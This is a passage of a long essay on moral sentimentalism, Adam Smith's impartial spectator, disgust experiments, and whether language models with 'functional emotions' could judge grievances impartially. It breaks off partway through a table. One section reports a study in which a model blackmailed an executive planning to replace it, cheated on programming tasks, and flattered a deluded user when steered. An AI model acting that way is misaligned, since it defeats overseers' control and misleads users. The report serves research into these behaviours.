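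Most experiments have used disgust, and Landy and Goodwin explain why. Rotten meat disgusts people even when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually includes the thought that somebody has behaved badly. If anger makes a judgment harsher, that thought might be responsible rather than the feeling. The feeling itself is a more likely cause when disgust has the same effect.

### Disgust from an irrelevant source

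Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized 64 people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word ("take" for some, "often" for others) and to forget the instruction. The participants then read six stories about misdeeds such as shoplifting, three of which contained their trigger word. In one version of a story about bribery, a congressman "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby, and in the other he "is often bribed" by it.

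Wheatley and Haidt analyzed the answers of the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction and found that they judged the misdeeds more harshly when the story contained their trigger word. Assistants also offered cookies, asking "Would you like to take a cookie?", and people with the trigger word "take" took about half as many as the others. In a second experiment, the difference in moral judgments was smaller and was statistically significant on only one of two tests. The trigger word had no significant effect on opinions of unrelated things such as shopping malls, so it did not make people more negative about everything.

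In the four experiments of *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues exposed people to a bad smell, sat them in a filthy room, had them recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a disgusting film clip. Each method made moral judgments harsher, though in the last three experiments the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily sensations.

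Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported the most striking result in 2011. They randomly gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet fruit punch or water, and had them rate the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment. The effects were very large for such a small amount of liquid. People who drank the bitter drink were harsher by 1.09 standard deviations than those who drank water, and by 1.22 than those who drank punch.

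Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. The drink still disgusted people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for water. But their moral judgments hardly changed, and those who drank fruit punch judged most harshly on average. The table shows average ratings of wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100. The stories were the same, except that the second hypnosis experiment replaced the one about a man who eats his dead dog with one about a woman who litters.

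| Experiment | People analyzed | With disgust | Without disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 73.9 | 64.7 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Bitter drink, replication | 1,137 | 70.7 | 68.9 (water), 71.3 (punch) |

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on disgust from irrelevant sources. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, so it explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in them. The 31 published experiments averaged 0.17, while the 19 unpublished ones averaged 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

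Among the published experiments, the less precise ones tended to report larger effects. This pattern can arise when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates how many such studies are missing and fills them in. It added ten studies, which lowered the average effect to −0.01. The correction involves some guesswork, since the pattern may have other causes, but the unpublished studies that Landy and Goodwin found support the same conclusion.

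They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because the experiments may have aroused disapproval as well as disgust. Someone made to fill in a questionnaire at a greasy desk, for example, may well be annoyed with the experimenter. An effect of 0.11 is also hard to study, because a researcher comparing two groups would need about 1,300 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Tastes and smells had larger effects in this analysis than pictures or memories did. But the largest of these effects came from the original experiment with the bitter drink, and Ghelfi and colleagues' results make it hard to trust. Other kinds of discomfort may affect judgment as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature, and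 those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also got mixed results in a more recent experiment, *Scents of right and wrong* (2026). They had 36 Chinese students judge the same acts on three occasions while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. The students condemned cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more strongly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one, but the strawberry may have made them more lenient rather than the fish making them harsher. The smells made no difference to judgments of impure acts such as drinking urine, where one prominent theory predicts the strongest effect. Among 93 children aged 3 to 6, smells affected only the four- to five-year-olds.

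### Whether a feeling is enough

Wheatley and Haidt's second experiment included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. People rated the wrongness of his conduct at 2.7 out of 100 when the story lacked the trigger word and 14.0 when it included the word. Some who read the version with the word looked for reasons to condemn him, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

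This is the best-known evidence that a feeling can be enough to produce condemnation, but the average rating of 14 is still near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale. Since no rating can be below 0, at most 28 percent of the participants can have rated Dan at 50 or higher. The hypnotic suggestion was therefore not enough to make most participants seriously condemn him.

Landy and Goodwin found 13 studies of this kind, in which disgust made people's judgments of innocent acts harsher by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The effect was again smaller in the unpublished studies (0.14, not significant) than in the published ones (0.33). *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two experiments that tested the claim directly, with 87 and 510 people. Disgust did not affect judgments of innocent or wrong acts, and the statistical analysis favored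 the conclusion that it has no effect.

Prinz also appeals to interviews in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked students about harmless violations of taboos. In one story, a brother and sister sleep together, using two forms of contraception. Many students insisted that this was wrong even after the interviewer had rejected all their reasons. Haidt called them "morally dumbfounded", and Prinz concludes that their emotions alone produced the judgment.

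Eggers doubts that many of the students had run out of reasons. When an interviewer told one student that the siblings could not possibly have a baby, she answered that the safest sex is abstinence, so she may still have worried about a small risk. Others may have stuck to their answer because they felt tricked. The interviewers also counted only what students said when asked for a verdict, so a student could in principle have felt revulsion before judging anything.

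Eggers adds that defenders of sufficiency often retreat to the claim that emotions can alter judgments in combination with other causes. That is a claim about influence, and it doesn't support the view that moral judgments *are* emotions. If disgust causes a judgment, the judgment must be distinct from that disgust. It may well be a belief, since emotions can cause beliefs, as when fear makes people believe that their plane will crash.

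### Emotion caused by the act itself

The drink, the smells and the hypnotic trigger words produce *incidental* emotion, which is unrelated to the act people are judging. *Integral* emotion is a response to the act itself. Strohminger's example of incidental emotion is a juror who has eaten a bad egg salad sandwich before reaching a verdict. If the evidence of a rape horrifies the same juror, her horror is integral.

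Only integral emotion has a place in Smith's theory, because his spectator's feelings come from imagining the situation. An onlooker who condemns the manager because the office smells of fish has not sympathized with anybody. The failure of the bitter drink experiment therefore doesn't count against Smith's theory.

Suppose a woman smells milk to check whether it is sour. If a bad smell from the drains doesn't change her verdict, she may still be using her nose and be able to tell the two smells apart. Likewise, people whose judgments aren't changed by a disgusting drink may know where their disgust comes from and ignore it. Strohminger gives two further reasons for treating the two kinds of emotion differently. Incidental emotion is usually present before people learn what happened, so it may affect which facts they notice, whereas integral emotion can arise only afterward. Incidental emotion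 might also have the most effect on tasks that normally involve no emotion, because no other feelings compete with it.

Positive results are no easier to interpret. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported in 2006 that a funny video clip made people more likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, but did not affect their answers about diverting the trolley. Some researchers concluded that people normally use emotion to reject the push. Strohminger objects that moods also affect memory, attention and arithmetic. If sad people did worse on a math exam, that would not show that mathematics requires emotion.

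Integral emotion is difficult to change without also changing the act. Nichols found that people treat a breach of etiquette more like a moral wrong if it is disgusting, such as a dinner guest spitting. But spitting also affects the other guests. Landy and Goodwin describe a later study of someone who spits into a napkin at a dinner party. People's judgments depended more on whether they thought anybody was worse off than on how disgusting they found it.

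Drugs avoid this difficulty because researchers can leave the story unchanged. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of the brain chemical serotonin, and compared it with another drug and a placebo. Citalopram made people more likely to judge that harming one person to save several is forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejection costs the other player money. The effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

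Crockett and colleagues infer that serotonin increases people's aversion to harming others. Their inference is the most direct support here for the claim that integral emotion influences judgment. But according to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, serotonin may also help people hold back from acting when they expect something unpleasant. The drug might therefore make people more cautious without strengthening their emotions. *Normal Human Variation* adds that the dilemmas are hypothetical and often have no agreed answer, so it would be rash to expect the same effect when nearly everyone agrees that someone ought to use force, as when a passenger overpowers a terrorist on a plane.

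In 2013 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues tried to dampen emotion with propranolol, a drug that slows the heart and reduces other bodily effects of stress. If bodily arousal makes people refuse to push the man, they should refuse less often after taking the drug. Instead, they refused more often than people who took a placebo, and again only when the harm was direct and personal. This is awkward for Prinz, who takes emotions to be perceptions of changes in the body. But the volunteers reported no change in mood, so the drug may have slowed their pulse without changing how they felt about the dilemmas.

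### Whether judgment requires emotion

In *Do emotions play an essential role in moral judgments?*, McAuliffe (2019) reviews research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt. He accepts that emotions often accompany moral judgments but finds little evidence that they cause or constitute them. Many of the best-known results have failed to replicate or have other explanations. In his view, people reliably feel emotions only when the conduct affects their own welfare or that of people they value, yet they also judge how strangers treat one another. McAuliffe concludes that psychologists should give up sentimentalism and study how people combine ideas of harm and welfare with their beliefs about the facts.

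One experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe fits this proposal well. Edward Royzman and colleagues asked people whether someone should commit incest if that were the only way to prevent a serious harm. If the strongest emotion decides, people who feel more disgust than sympathy should say no. But people's answers depended more on which choice they thought would do the least harm than on the balance of their feelings. The emotions here were integral, so this result counts against sentimentalism more directly than the failure of the bitter drink does. The result is still a correlation, and people may want to minimize harm partly because they are concerned for others.

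McAuliffe defines sentimentalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment requires an emotion to be present, so a sentimentalist can reply that he has refuted only one version of the theory. Smith rejected that version when he said that a busy passer-by can approve of a stranger's grief while feeling almost nothing. Smith would also have expected McAuliffe's observation about strangers, since people rarely stop to imagine a stranger's situation in full. In *What is sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen (2019) gives a similar reply to Joshua May, whose case for rationalism resembles McAuliffe's. Kauppinen agrees that many claims about the influence of emotion are exaggerated, but argues that the findings are compatible with many of the key arguments for sentimentalism.

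The reply works, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a judgment can depend on a disposition that people aren't exercising, the theory is no longer contradicted by experiments in which people feel nothing as they judge, or in which an added emotion doesn't change their judgments. Researchers would have to find out whether people who lack the disposition judge differently, so the relevant evidence again comes from patients and psychopaths.

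McAuliffe's observation is also a problem for anyone collecting data for a sympathy model. Smith's standard is what people with no stake in the matter feel, but according to McAuliffe, such people don't reliably feel anything. If the grievance officer asks twenty strangers how much resentment they share with the clerk, some may answer 5 because it seems reasonable, even if they feel no resentment. A model trained on their answers would learn what people consider reasonable, which may differ from what they would feel if they imagined the scene properly. Researchers could check for this by giving half the strangers a few minutes to imagine being the clerk before they answer.

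None of these experiments included a judge without emotion. Someone who drinks water instead of a bitter liquid still has all her usual feelings, and so, apparently, do people on propranolol. Emotion might be indispensable to judgment even if slightly more or less of it makes no difference. Even switching off all the participants' emotions for an hour would make them more like people who suffered a brain injury in adulthood than like a system that never had emotions.

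The experiments therefore give no good reason to think that a system must feel in order to judge, but they also don't show that it can judge without feeling. They do weaken the argument that a sympathy model would be fairer than a human judge because it can't be upset by something irrelevant, such as a bad lunch. If Landy and Goodwin are right, such upsets barely affect human judgments either.

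## Whether language models are without sentiments

So far we have stipulated that the sympathy model has no feelings. A company that wanted one would probably build it from a large language model, and such models may not fit the stipulation. Their emotional writing is weak evidence that they have emotions, because they learned to write from people who do. Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that one of the company's models has internal states, which they call functional emotions, that influence its behavior much as emotions influence people's.

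### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. They used 171 emotion words, including "resentful", "grateful" and "sympathetic", and 100 topics, such as an employee finding out that a junior colleague earns more. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination, or 1,200 per emotion. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

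The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. Let *a*ₑ be the average activation for the stories about emotion *e*, and *ā* the average across all 171 emotions. The vector for the emotion is the difference:

*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − *ā*.

Subtracting *ā* removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. They could then measure how active each vector was while the model read or wrote other text.

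The vectors respond to situations even when nobody names the emotion. In one test, a user writes that he feels great because he has taken Tylenol and his pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vector was therefore registering more than the user's mood. Smith's onlooker also responds to the situation when he pities the cheerful madman.

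Another case resembles resentment on behalf of others. A user wanted features that would keep young, low-income players spending money on a game with elements of chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed how these features would exploit the players, and less active once it refused. The researchers found such cases by looking at the transcripts where a vector was most active, so this case doesn't show how often the model reacts this way.

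### Effects on preferences and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

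These correlations could arise even if the vectors don't influence the choices, since pleasant activities might activate both the "blissful" vector and whatever makes the model choose them. The researchers therefore steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15 percent after a loss of 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation.

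Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one simulation, an early version of it worked as a company's email assistant. An executive was about to have it replaced, and it learned that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0. A large amount of "angry" made the model tell the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. In programming tasks with no honest solution, "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

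With enough of the "loving" vector added, the model encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. An assistant in that state might also agree too readily with whoever brings it a complaint, so a functional emotion can threaten impartiality even if the model feels nothing.

### Other models and the names of the vectors

The main difference among the vectors corresponds to how pleasant the emotions are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma 2 not trained as an assistant. In that model, the second main difference, between intense and quiet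 emotions, appeared only under some conditions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

These replications make it likely that language models generally organize emotion concepts in a similar way. But as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a much simpler analysis of the stories, or even of the emotion words alone, might reveal the same organization. Effects on behavior matter more here, but there is less evidence of them from other models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found the link between emotion vectors and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested. The measured effects ranged from under 20 to over 7,500, mostly because the models' activations are distributed differently, so a larger number doesn't mean a stronger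 emotion.

A vector's effect may also come from something other than the concept it is named after. Researchers usually compare the effect with that of a random vector, or of no vector at all. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) adds a stricter comparison, with a vector for a competing concept. Vectors for two rival ethical frameworks had interchangeable effects, which suggests that each controlled something the frameworks share. Anthropic's vectors pass a rough version of this test. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common while "desperate" made it more common, so the vectors do more than make the model positive or negative. Smith's theory depends on a finer distinction, whether "resentful" has different effects from "disgusted" or "upset".

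### Whether the vectors change moral verdicts

Preferences and conduct are different from moral verdicts, and the blackmail experiment came closest to testing verdicts when the researchers reduced the "nervous" vector. The model then blackmailed more often and showed fewer moral reservations, and in one transcript called the blackmail "ethically justified".

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested moral verdicts directly, using other vectors and mainly Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adding disgust made the model condemn misdeeds more strongly, though it still condemned the more harmful ones most. Adding anger made it recommend harsher punishments in legal cases, but also made it more generous to people seeking welfare, whereas angry people give less. Tak and colleagues suspect that their vector mixed personal anger with moral outrage, which again shows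 how hard it is to know what a vector represents.

Tak and colleagues also tried telling the model in the prompt to have an emotion. It then reasoned *about* the emotion, such as that it should avoid gambling because the user wanted it to show fear. When they used a vector instead, the reasoning itself became fearful. They compare prompting to predicting people with a theory of emotion, and using a vector to simulating them. A sympathy model might therefore do some simulating after all, if its own functional emotions affect its predictions. Saim and Jiang used a somewhat different method from both, giving the emotion to a person in the story.

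In these experiments, though, the researchers induce the emotion separately from the case, like the disgust from a bitter drink. The experiments show that such a state can affect a verdict, but not that it normally does. A better test would be to suppress the "resentful" vector while a model reads about the manager mocking the clerk. If the model then predicted that onlookers' resentment would be 3 instead of 5, and suppressing "disgusted" or "sad" had no such effect, its functional resentment would be helping it predict theirs. If the prediction stayed at 5, the model apparently wouldn't need functional resentment to make it.

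### Whose anger it is

If the "angry" vector is active while a model reads the clerk's complaint, the model may be representing the clerk's anger, the onlookers' anger or the assistant's own reaction. It could represent other people's anger without being angry itself, just as a novelist can keep track of her characters' anger while she is in a good mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses much the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. It distinguishes the current speaker from the other one, but replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names made little difference. While the model processes a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's emotions or the situation, and just before the reply they change to suit the reply. In each of eight test conversations, the "loving" vector became more active at that point, even when the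 user was angry or afraid.

The researchers compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character the author is writing. They reject the conclusion that the character's anger is only make-believe, because the model does its work by playing the assistant. An actor's threat on stage isn't a real threat, but an assistant with access to email can send a real one. This is a good reason to take functional emotions seriously. It doesn't establish that anybody was angry, though, since a forged letter can do real damage even if nobody felt the anger it expresses.

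Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, says better evidence would show that the emotion depends on the system's own history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts learned from text do not fully explain it. In one suggestive case from Anthropic's study, the "desperate" vector became active during a long programming task when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used. But the model may have learned from stories that running out of something is alarming. Zare proposes comparing a limit that really stops the system with one that a prompt merely describes. If only the real limit changed how the system planned, that would be some evidence of a concern of its own.

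People's emotions also last. A widow is still grieving while she answers a question about train times. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for similarly lasting emotional states in a language model by training a classifier to recognize a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about other things. On dialogues like those it had learned from, the classifier identified hidden emotions 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it. They found no emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. The model may instead look back at the earlier text and reconstruct the emotion whenever it matters for the next words, though the researchers can't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

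### What an emotion is

Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Whether it has emotions depends on what an emotion is, which the main theories define differently.

William James argued in 1884 that an exciting event changes the body, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur" is the emotion. He limited the theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, which clearly include anger. A language model has no body, so on this theory it has no anger, whatever its vectors do. A theorist who defined emotion by feeling alone would still require some experience, which steering experiments cannot detect.

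Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold instead that emotions are judgments. In Nussbaum's account, an angry person believes that someone willingly did significant damage to her or to someone or something close to her, and that punishing the wrongdoer would be right. Her pulse has no bearing on whether she is angry. Smith's spectator wouldn't quite be angry in this sense, because the clerk isn't close to him, but the theory could easily allow for indignation on a stranger's behalf.

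Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, uses the control of emotions to argue that a machine could be angry without feeling anything. Suppose someone harms Carlos, who has practiced breathing exercises for years, and he calms himself until his body is relaxed and he feels almost nothing. He still judges that the other person wronged him, and he may act on that judgment later. If he is still angry, neither the feeling nor the bodily tension is essential to anger. The judgment remains, and Vaidya thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine could make such a judgment and use it in reasoning and action without experiencing anything.

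One objection is that Carlos goes through several kinds of anger as his feelings change. Vaidya replies that Carlos would then have a new emotion every time his pulse slowed a little, even if he noticed no difference. That reply is fair, but a simpler objection remains. Many people in Carlos's position would say, "I'm not angry any more, but he did wrong me." Vaidya's argument requires Carlos to be angry still at that point, and someone who identifies anger with a feeling will deny that he is. And even if Carlos is angry while calm, he can feel anger and has just done so. In this he resembles Smith's passer-by.

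A judgment theory also can't show that a sympathy model is fit to judge. If indignation at the manager is the judgment that he did wrong, the model must be able to judge before it can be indignant. Anyone who doubts that the model's "That was wrong" expresses a judgment will doubt its indignation for the same reason.

Vaidya excludes sympathy, empathy and compassion from his argument because he regards them as essentially feelings. On his view, a machine could be angry at the manager but could not feel for the clerk. Such a machine would lack much of what Smith's spectator has, though Smith uses "sympathy" more broadly, to include shared anger.

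Other theories define emotions by what they do. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares "emotion" with "memory". People experience remembering, but we don't usually think a laptop experiences anything when it retrieves a picture from memory. Similarly, a system might have something like emotions without feelings. The comparison makes the functional definition easy to accept, but it also shows that meeting the definition doesn't establish that a system feels anything.

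Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that emotions don't require conscious feeling but set a higher functional standard, under which an emotion must interpret a situation and then reorganize how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action. In their view, Claude partly meets the first condition but not the second, because its vectors affect what it writes in the same way as any other feature of the context.

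They also object that Anthropic found one consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas in human brains the patterns vary. But averaging 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much they differ, so the vectors don't show that the model's emotions are uniform. The objection about reorganization is stronger. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so fear can't speed up that computation. But its attention does vary, and researchers could measure whether a "terrified" vector narrows that attention. When Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed "calm", the model's reasoning became frantic and full of interruptions, which looks like more than a change in word choice.

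### From emotions to sentiments

Prinz requires a judge to have sentiments, which are emotional dispositions, and the tired nurse keeps hers even while she is numb. A model likewise wouldn't need to be in an emotional state all the time to have sentiments, so the failure to find a lasting emotional state doesn't rule them out. If the model reliably enters the "angry" state when it reads about people exploiting others, the disposition could lie in its trained connections, which stay the same between conversations.

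The table shows when such a tendency would count as a sentiment.

| View of emotion | Is a functional emotion enough? | Would a stable tendency toward it be a sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of bodily changes (James) | No | No |
| Judgment (Solomon, Nussbaum) | Only if it includes a real judgment | Yes, on the same condition |
| Judgment in some cases, feeling in others (Vaidya) | Possibly for anger, but not for sympathy | Possibly for anger |
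| Interpretation and reorganized processing (Goldenberg and Gross) | Not on present evidence | Only if the processing changes too |
| Influence on behavior like that of an emotion (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in a functional sense |

Given the present findings, a functional emotion is clearly enough for a sentiment only in the last row. Even there, the tendency is a disposition to *feel* only if "feel" doesn't imply experience. Prinz's own theory ties emotions to the body, so it belongs with the first row.

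It is also unclear how stable these tendencies are. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active after the model was trained as an assistant, and "playful" and "spiteful" less active, in both neutral and difficult conversations. This looks like a change of temperament. But if a user asks the model to play a cheerful swindler, its functional emotions may change to suit the part, whereas a nurse who plays a swindler in an amateur production can still care about her patients afterwards.

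Zare accepts that current models have limited functional emotions, but denies that they have the stable dispositions Aristotle called character. To have these, a system would need a stake in its own continued functioning, a history that changes how it responds, and a lasting model of itself that ties that history to its values. A stored log of old conversations isn't enough if the system only consults it as it would any other text. Smith's spectator, who has nothing at stake in the clerk's case, may not need to meet all of these demanding conditions.

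Zare also proposes a way to tell a disposition from a role. Researchers would push a model away from its usual response for some time, then stop and see whether the response returned without any reminder of how to behave. They would compare it with a model that had behaved the same way beforehand, but only because a prompt told it to. In the clerk's case, they might suppress resentment during a series of complaints, then stop suppressing it and present new ones. Recovery in the trained model but not in the prompted one would suggest that the trained model had a disposition of its own. It would not show that the disposition was good, because a bad one, such as a grudge, can return just as reliably.

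## Impartial verdicts from an outside system

A language model, whatever it has in place of sentiments, doesn't work in the clerk's office. It has no friends there, doesn't fear the manager, and has never wanted the clerk's desk. The grievance officer may see this as the best reason to consult one. How good a reason it is depends on whether impartiality requires an absence of emotion or only an absence of favoritism, and on what happens to people who get their impartial verdicts from outside.

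### Two kinds of dispassion

Roderick Firth required his ideal observer to be dispassionate. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes this requirement in two ways. In the weaker sense, the observer is immune to the distorting influence of some emotions. In the stronger sense, the observer is unaffected by emotions in general, even love and compassion. A sympathy model meets the stronger requirement, while a referee with no grudge against either team meets the weaker one even if a vicious tackle makes her angry.

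The stronger sense of dispassion creates a problem for Firth's theory. Richard Brandt interpreted the observer's reaction as a feeling of approval. Kawall stresses that on theories of this kind, actions are right *because* an ideal observer would favor them. So if favoring an action means feeling approval of it, an observer with no feelings would favor nothing, and nothing would be right. Firth can avoid this result by requiring only the weaker sense of dispassion, or by allowing a reaction that isn't a feeling.

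Jonathan Harrison complained in 1956 that Firth's theory neglects the moral role of emotions. Yet his alternative, which defines morality by an ideal moral reaction, also requires a dispassionate being to have that reaction. Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that the being must be passionate, because passion provides a motive for action and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. Those are good reasons for people to want a standard they can care about, but they don't show that a dispassionate being would react wrongly.

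Smith's spectator, like the referee, is dispassionate only in the weaker sense. He also has some habits of feeling that a designer of impartial judges might not want.

### Luck, rank and fashion

Sayre-McCord calls these habits "irregularities of sentiment". Some arise because people can imagine certain misfortunes more easily than others. Smith thinks that losing a leg is a more real calamity than losing a mistress, but that a tragedy about a lost leg would be ridiculous, since the audience can imagine heartbreak much better than bodily pain. People also sympathize more fully with joy than with sorrow, and Smith thinks this is why they show off their wealth and hide their poverty.

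Luck has a similar influence. People are more grateful to someone who helped them than to someone who tried just as hard and failed, and they punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Fashion, custom and rank also affect approval. In Smith's theory, even an impartial spectator has these tendencies, so they help determine what people deserve as well as what others think they deserve.

Smith sets limits by giving examples of fashionable or customary conduct, and of conduct by powerful people, that the spectator would condemn, though Sayre-McCord finds it unclear where he draws the line. Smith also wavers about luck. He says that the spectator's esteem is steady and doesn't depend on fortune, then immediately observes that spectators admire successful ventures they would have condemned as reckless and unjust if the ventures had failed.

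Suppose the manager plans to mock the clerk over the office loudspeaker. If the loudspeaker works, impartial onlookers feel resentment at level 5. If it breaks down and the clerk only finds the script the next day, their resentment is at level 2, although the manager's motive is the same. A faithful sympathy model therefore predicts these two different levels.

The company may think that a broken loudspeaker shouldn't help the manager, and ask its engineers to make the model score both cases the same. They then have to decide whether that score should be a 5, a 2 or something in between. A 2 lets the manager off lightly for a real humiliation, while with a 5 the clerk might demand as much for one that never took place. The engineers can't use the onlookers' feelings to choose the score, because those feelings are what they are correcting. Once they have chosen, the model no longer predicts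 what Smith's spectator feels, because its verdict depends partly on the company's choice.

So a faithful model reproduces the irregularities, and correcting them makes the model depend on whoever chose the corrections. *Justice After Identity* describes the same difficulty in rebalancing a language model's training data to include neglected points of view: "every corrective intervention recreates the original problem of justice". The model's designers could weight people's views by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and each choice favors some conception of justice.

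### Reviewing one's own approvals

Smith would have left most of the irregularities alone, because he thought they were useful. Letting results count gives people an incentive to do good, not just to mean well. It also removes a strong temptation to pry into people's intentions. He argues that the influence of fashion, custom and rank helps keep society orderly and political authority stable.

The argument about prying applies well to the office. A system that ignored results and judged only intentions would need a great deal of evidence about what employees were thinking, and the company might start reading their private messages to get it. The argument about rank is much less persuasive there. If onlookers resent an insult less when it comes from a senior manager, a model that accurately reproduces their reactions will judge senior managers' insults more leniently, and a company doesn't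 need that leniency to keep its managers' authority stable.

Smith defends the spectator by appealing to usefulness, although he denies that usefulness is the basic standard of morality. In his view, the pleasure someone gets from wrongdoing does nothing to justify it, so happiness counts only when it passes some other test. Sayre-McCord resolves this apparent conflict by arguing that people have to examine their moral standards with the standards they already have. The spectator himself gives weight to usefulness when nothing improper is involved, so Smith can mention the benefits of letting luck count without relying on a rival theory.

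A standard can fail this kind of review. People may notice that they excuse the powerful and find that they disapprove of doing so. In Sayre-McCord's account, this gives them a reason to think their approvals were mistaken. Passing the review proves less, because even a bad standard might pass when people judge it by that same standard.

Designers could avoid choosing the corrections on their own by asking a group of informed and disinterested people to review their own responses. Researchers could show them that their resentment was 5 for the broadcast insult and 2 for the failed one, and ask whether they stand by the difference. They could then repeat the exercise with insults from senior and junior staff. People might keep the difference based on luck but withdraw the one based on rank, and the model would then learn to predict their revised responses.

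A faithful model could help with such a review by estimating the resentment in a thousand pairs of complaints that differ only in the offender's rank. This could reveal a pattern that no single onlooker would notice in his own reactions. The onlookers would still have to judge whether the pattern is unjust, since the model has no approvals of its own to revise.

Somebody still has to decide which patterns to put to people and how to word the question, and the wording may matter a lot. Smith observes that everyone accepts in the abstract that luck is irrelevant to merit but lets it count in particular cases. A model that learned from answers to the general question would therefore give the two loudspeaker cases the same figure, while a model that learned from answers about particular cases would give them different figures. Sayre-McCord adds that no review is final, because people may later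 find new grounds for worry. The company would have to repeat the exercise, and it should record every correction so that the clerk can dispute it.

### A war-crimes appeal

An experiment with judges shows how differently people and a language model can treat a party's character. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, based on the real case of a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians. The judges had to decide whether someone can be guilty of aiding a crime if he did not direct his help specifically toward it.

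The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier decision that favored upholding the conviction, and others read one that favored reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The differences between the two men had no bearing on the legal question. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

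In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Earlier decision favors | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
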